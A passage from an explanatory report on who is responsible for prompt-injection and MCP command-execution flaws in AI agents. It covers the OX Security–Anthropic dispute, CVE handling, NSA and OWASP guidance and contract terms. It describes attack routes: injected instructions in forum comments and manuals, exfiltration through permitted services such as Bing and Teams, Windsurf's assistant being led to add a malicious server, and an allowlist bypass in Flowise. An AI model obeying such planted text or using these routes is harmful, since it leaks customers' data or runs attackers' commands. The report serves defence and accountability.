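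The outsider can still look for a permitted route. The attacks on Copilot sent data through Bing and Teams, both allowed destinations. A limit on the firm's own network does not affect requests that a vendor's servers make. An injected instruction could also put a customer's details in a search query to a permitted service, so the firm may want to block queries that contain account numbers or email addresses.

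The detector is more useful after a limit has reduced the number of cases to check. If the model obeyed the planted text, the firm would be holding 21 emails for approval, including one that would carry out the theft. If each email depended on one outside response, running the detector on those 21 responses would produce an average of 0.2 false alarms and catch the theft 95 percent of the time. The employee could check the flagged emails first, and if the detector missed the theft, that email would still need approval before it was sent.

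## Who is expected to fix a weakness in someone else's service?

The support firm can hold an email to an unfamiliar address, but it can't delete the outsider's comment, change how a search service converts pages to text, or retrain the model. It depends on other companies for those repairs, and each can reasonably argue that the job belongs to someone else.

Only the forum company can remove the comment for every reader at once, but it can argue that it hosts lawful text. The comment contains no malicious code, and a person who reads it can ignore the strange sentence about ticket histories. Deleting every post that resembles an instruction to an AI system would also remove discussions of how to stop such instructions.

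The search company can reply that it ranked the thread highly because the thread answers the customer's question, and that it doesn't know what the agent can do with the page. This argument is weaker if the service removed the styling that showed a passage was hidden.

The MCP specification makes servers responsible for sanitising what their tools return. The documentation server's owner can still say that the server returned the manual as written, including the commands in it.

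The model provider can point out that no model is immune to injected instructions, and that only the firm knows whether an email to a customer's accountant is legitimate. This is a good argument for the firm to set limits, but it is less convincing when the provider also runs the search and encrypts the pages, because the firm then can't check them.

The firm allowed the agent to email anyone, and nobody else could have set that permission, even though the firm didn't write the injected instruction and may not have been able to read it.

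### OX Security's dispute with Anthropic

In April 2026, the security company OX Security and Anthropic, which created MCP, had a similar public disagreement over who should fix weaknesses that allow command execution, in which an attacker runs programs on someone else's computer. Most of the cases did not involve injected instructions, but the companies involved had to explain whose job the repair was.

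An MCP client can connect to a remote server or start one on its own machine. To start one, it runs a command from its configuration, then communicates with the server through a local channel called stdio. Many developers use Anthropic's software development kits (SDKs), ready-made code for MCP that runs whatever command the configuration contains. If the command doesn't start an MCP server, the client reports an error, but only after the command has run.

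Running the command is safe enough when a firm's own developers write it, but becomes dangerous when an application lets outsiders supply it, for example through a settings page on the public internet. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* reports that the researchers ran commands on six live platforms this way. They also submitted a harmful test server to 11 MCP directories, and nine accepted it.

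One case did begin with prompt injection. When the code editor Windsurf processed a hostile web page, instructions on the page could make Windsurf's assistant add a malicious local server to the configuration. The server's command then ran without any approval from the user.

OX Security estimated that the problem affected software with more than 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 servers. The download figure is a poor measure of how many systems an attacker could take over. According to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, it includes 73 million downloads of the Python SDK, 57 million of LiteLLM and 22 million of FastMCP. LiteLLM and FastMCP depend on the SDK, so one installation may be counted twice, and many of these applications may never give an outsider access to the configuration. The researchers' count of 7,374 vulnerable servers on the public internet is a better measure.

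### Why Anthropic called the behaviour expected

OX Security contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026. In the reply that flyingpenguin quotes, Anthropic said the behaviour was "an explicit part of how stdio MCP servers work" and the design was a secure default. LangChain, whose toolkit passes commands to Anthropic's code, answered that application authors must check input from untrusted sources.

ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* quotes another Anthropic statement that the issue was not a valid vulnerability because the user has to approve the change to a file. That describes a coding assistant that asks before it edits its configuration, but it doesn't seem to describe the SDKs, which run the command without asking.

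According to TechTalks' *Anthropic’s MCP vulnerability* (2026), the suppliers' main argument is that a universal standard should be flexible and not restrict what developers can run. There is also a technical argument for Anthropic's position. Code meant to start programs has to run commands, and the SDK can't distinguish a command written by a developer from one written by a stranger.

Anthropic did change its security guidance, which now recommends using MCP adapters "with caution", especially those for stdio. SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks* describes this as the company's only apparent action. The researchers replied that developers are not security engineers, and that tens of thousands of them can't each be expected to discover the same problem in code they trust. They had proposed four changes:

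- Clients would start servers only from a fixed description of each one, not from a free-form command.
- The SDKs would block high-risk programs by default.
- A developer who wanted to run arbitrary commands would have to switch on a setting marked as dangerous.
- Directories would require a signed security description from a publisher whose identity they had verified.

Anthropic declined all four, according to flyingpenguin, whose author promotes a competing tool.

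Both sides can cite Flowise, a tool for building agents. Its developers followed Anthropic's recommendation and allowed only certain commands. The researchers got around this in one step because one of the permitted programs could start others. This is good evidence that careful developers can still get the check wrong. But a list of blocked or permitted programs inside the SDK could fail in the same way, and a warning would not have helped Flowise's developers, who already knew about the danger. Of the four proposals, only the fixed descriptions would clearly have prevented that attack, and they would also have removed some of the flexibility that the suppliers were defending.

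OX Security has the better argument about defaults. When many unrelated teams make the same mistake with the same function, changing the function is likely to protect more people than adding another line to the documentation. An informed developer would need only one line of code to use the setting marked as dangerous. Anthropic's position is still accurate for an operator that writes its own launch commands and lets nobody else edit them. The support firm could check in an afternoon whether it meets those conditions.

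Identifying the supplier takes some care in MCP's case. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol has critical security flaw exposed* notes that the Linux Foundation now governs MCP, while Anthropic maintains the reference SDKs where the behaviour originates.

### What happens to a vulnerability report

Someone who finds a flaw normally reports it privately to whoever maintains the software. If the maintainer accepts the report, the flaw usually gets a CVE, a number in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Companies compare their software with that catalogue, so they often learn from a CVE that they need to update.

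OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* lists 17 products with the command-execution problem. Twelve have a CVE, three have none, and two were still pending. The differences don't match the severity of the flaws. DocsGPT and Letta had nearly the same critical flaw, and both had fixed it on their own websites, but only DocsGPT got a CVE. LangFlow, which let an outsider take over a server without logging in, had no CVE. OX Security reported that flaw on 11 January, and the maintainers acknowledged it on 18 March.

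Among coding assistants, only Windsurf received a CVE. The others required the user to approve at least one step, and their makers don't count an attack as a vulnerability if the user allowed the change. OX Security objects that users may approve the change without knowing what the new configuration contains. The support firm has the same problem when an employee approves an email without reading it.

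Suppliers that rejected reports gave three main reasons. Some said their product was supposed to let users run code. Others said they only provided the connection, so developers were responsible for what they built on it. The third group ran the code in an isolated environment, where it couldn't reach other customers' data. OX Security accepts this last point but notes that an attacker could still use the machine for free computing power, such as to mine cryptocurrency.

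Rejecting a report leaves some affected firms without a warning. OX Security lists no CVE for Anthropic's SDKs, so a firm that monitors the CVE catalogue could learn that LiteLLM needs an update, but not that its in-house application has the same flaw. To learn that, it would have to come across the researchers' report, the press coverage or Anthropic's revised guidance. Customers of three products have even less information, because the advisory withholds the products' names.

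A CVE doesn't guarantee a fix. When OX Security published its findings, its table of ten CVEs marked three as patched, one as having led to a warning, and six only as reported.

The Model Context Protocol project's security policy covers flaws in the specification and the official SDKs. A maintainer who receives a report checks whether other SDKs have the same flaw, so that all the affected SDKs can release fixes together. The policy also lists intended behaviours that don't count as vulnerabilities. It says the SDKs don't protect a client from a malicious local server, because starting the server already lets it run code, and that the stdio connection "is not a sandbox". A separate *Security Policy* for the project's reference servers excludes them from vulnerability reporting because they are teaching examples. A developer who uses one in production takes on the risk of any flaws in it.

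Suppose the support firm wants to report an injected instruction in a user's note in the manual. The MCP project would probably consider this the responsibility of the documentation server's owner, since neither the specification nor an SDK has malfunctioned. The owner could delete the note, but that would not change the model's behaviour or warn the owners of other servers that carry the same text. MCP has a Security Interest Group, which Model Context Protocol describes as the first stop for security topics. It passes validated reports to the responsible group within the project, but it has no control over forums, search companies or model providers.

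### What official guidance asks for

The US National Security Agency (NSA) addressed its May 2026 guidance mainly to organisations that adopt MCP. NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes the protocol's security as "highly dependent on implementation discipline rather than protocol guarantees". Its recommendations include the following:

- choose servers that someone still maintains, and audit their code
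- use a local server for private data when possible
- send outgoing connections through a filter that permits only specific addresses
- treat the output of every tool as untrusted, even if the organisation has already vetted the tool
- log every tool call with its exact inputs, the identities involved and, where feasible, a hash of the result
- keep an inventory of MCP tools and scan the network for servers that nobody approved.

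These are recommendations, with no deadline or penalty. The support firm could adopt most of them alone, but others need the supplier's help. For example, the NSA advises signing MCP messages and giving them an expiry time, which achieves little unless the receiving server checks the signature. The firm also can't run the documentation server locally if its owner offers only a remote version.

The NSA puts only part of the burden on adopters and also calls for clearer protocol specifications. It notes that once a user has approved a server, the server can often gain new capabilities without further approval. The guidance came out two months before the July revision of MCP, so some of its criticisms, such as those of servers that send requests to clients, describe the older rules. TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol* had already reported that the specification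 leaves consent, privacy and tool safety to the companies that build hosts, clients and servers, because the protocol can't enforce them. The revision left the main responsibility with those companies.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security advice, has a guide, also voluntary, to using other people's MCP servers. According to SC Media's *MCP servers emerge as new supply chain risk as real attacks accelerate*, OWASP asks organisations to understand what each server has permission to do, restrict and validate its behaviour, and monitor it continuously.

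SC Media's example of Smithery, a company that hosts MCP servers, shows what an operator can and cannot do by following such advice. A flaw in the way Smithery built servers exposed a credential with broad control over more than 3,000 of them. A customer could have limited what its own server was able to reach, and might have noticed strange traffic after an attack. But the flaw was in Smithery's systems, so only Smithery could repair it.

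The UK National Cyber Security Centre's post on prompt injection is also advice and imposes no duty on anyone. If the post is right that a complete fix may never come, an operator can't just wait for a supplier to solve the problem.

### What the firm could ask for in a contract

Voluntary guidance is more useful to an operator if a supplier agrees to it in writing. The operator could ask the supplier for four things it can't produce itself. Vendors already provide parts of some of them as product features.

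| Term | What the firm could do with it | What vendors provide now |
|---|---|---|
| Author fields | Give a stranger's note less authority than one from the owner's staff | Anthropic documents none for web search, and MCP has no standard one |
| Notice of changes | Review a tool's new description before the agent reads it | A client can compare descriptions itself, but can't see changes to a remote server's code |
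| Access to logs | Find which text the agent read before it acted | Microsoft lists the files and messages Copilot used; Salesforce can store prompts and answers if the customer switches this on |
| Notice of incidents | Warn customers and search for related thefts | Microsoft published an entry for SearchLeak, but a public entry doesn't tell a customer whether someone took its data |

A supplier can change or withdraw a product feature, so the firm would want the contract to specify how long the supplier must keep logs and how soon it must notify the firm. A search company could promise only to pass on the author fields that the forum supplies. A small firm that pays a few cents per search has little power to negotiate, and may do better by choosing a supplier that already offers most of what it needs.

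The contract could also specify who pays after a theft, which the NSA's guidance doesn't address. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic's position may imply that a breached company is itself to blame for misconfiguring MCP, but this is a journalist's interpretation of a security policy, not a legal ruling.

EchoLeak, ForcedLeak, SearchLeak and ReLeak offer little guidance on liability, because they were research demonstrations and had no known victims who could claim a loss. In a real claim, the support firm would have to show what its agent had read and which company had delivered it. If the search provider had encrypted the pages and the ticket company kept the only full log, the firm would need evidence held by the companies it was claiming against.
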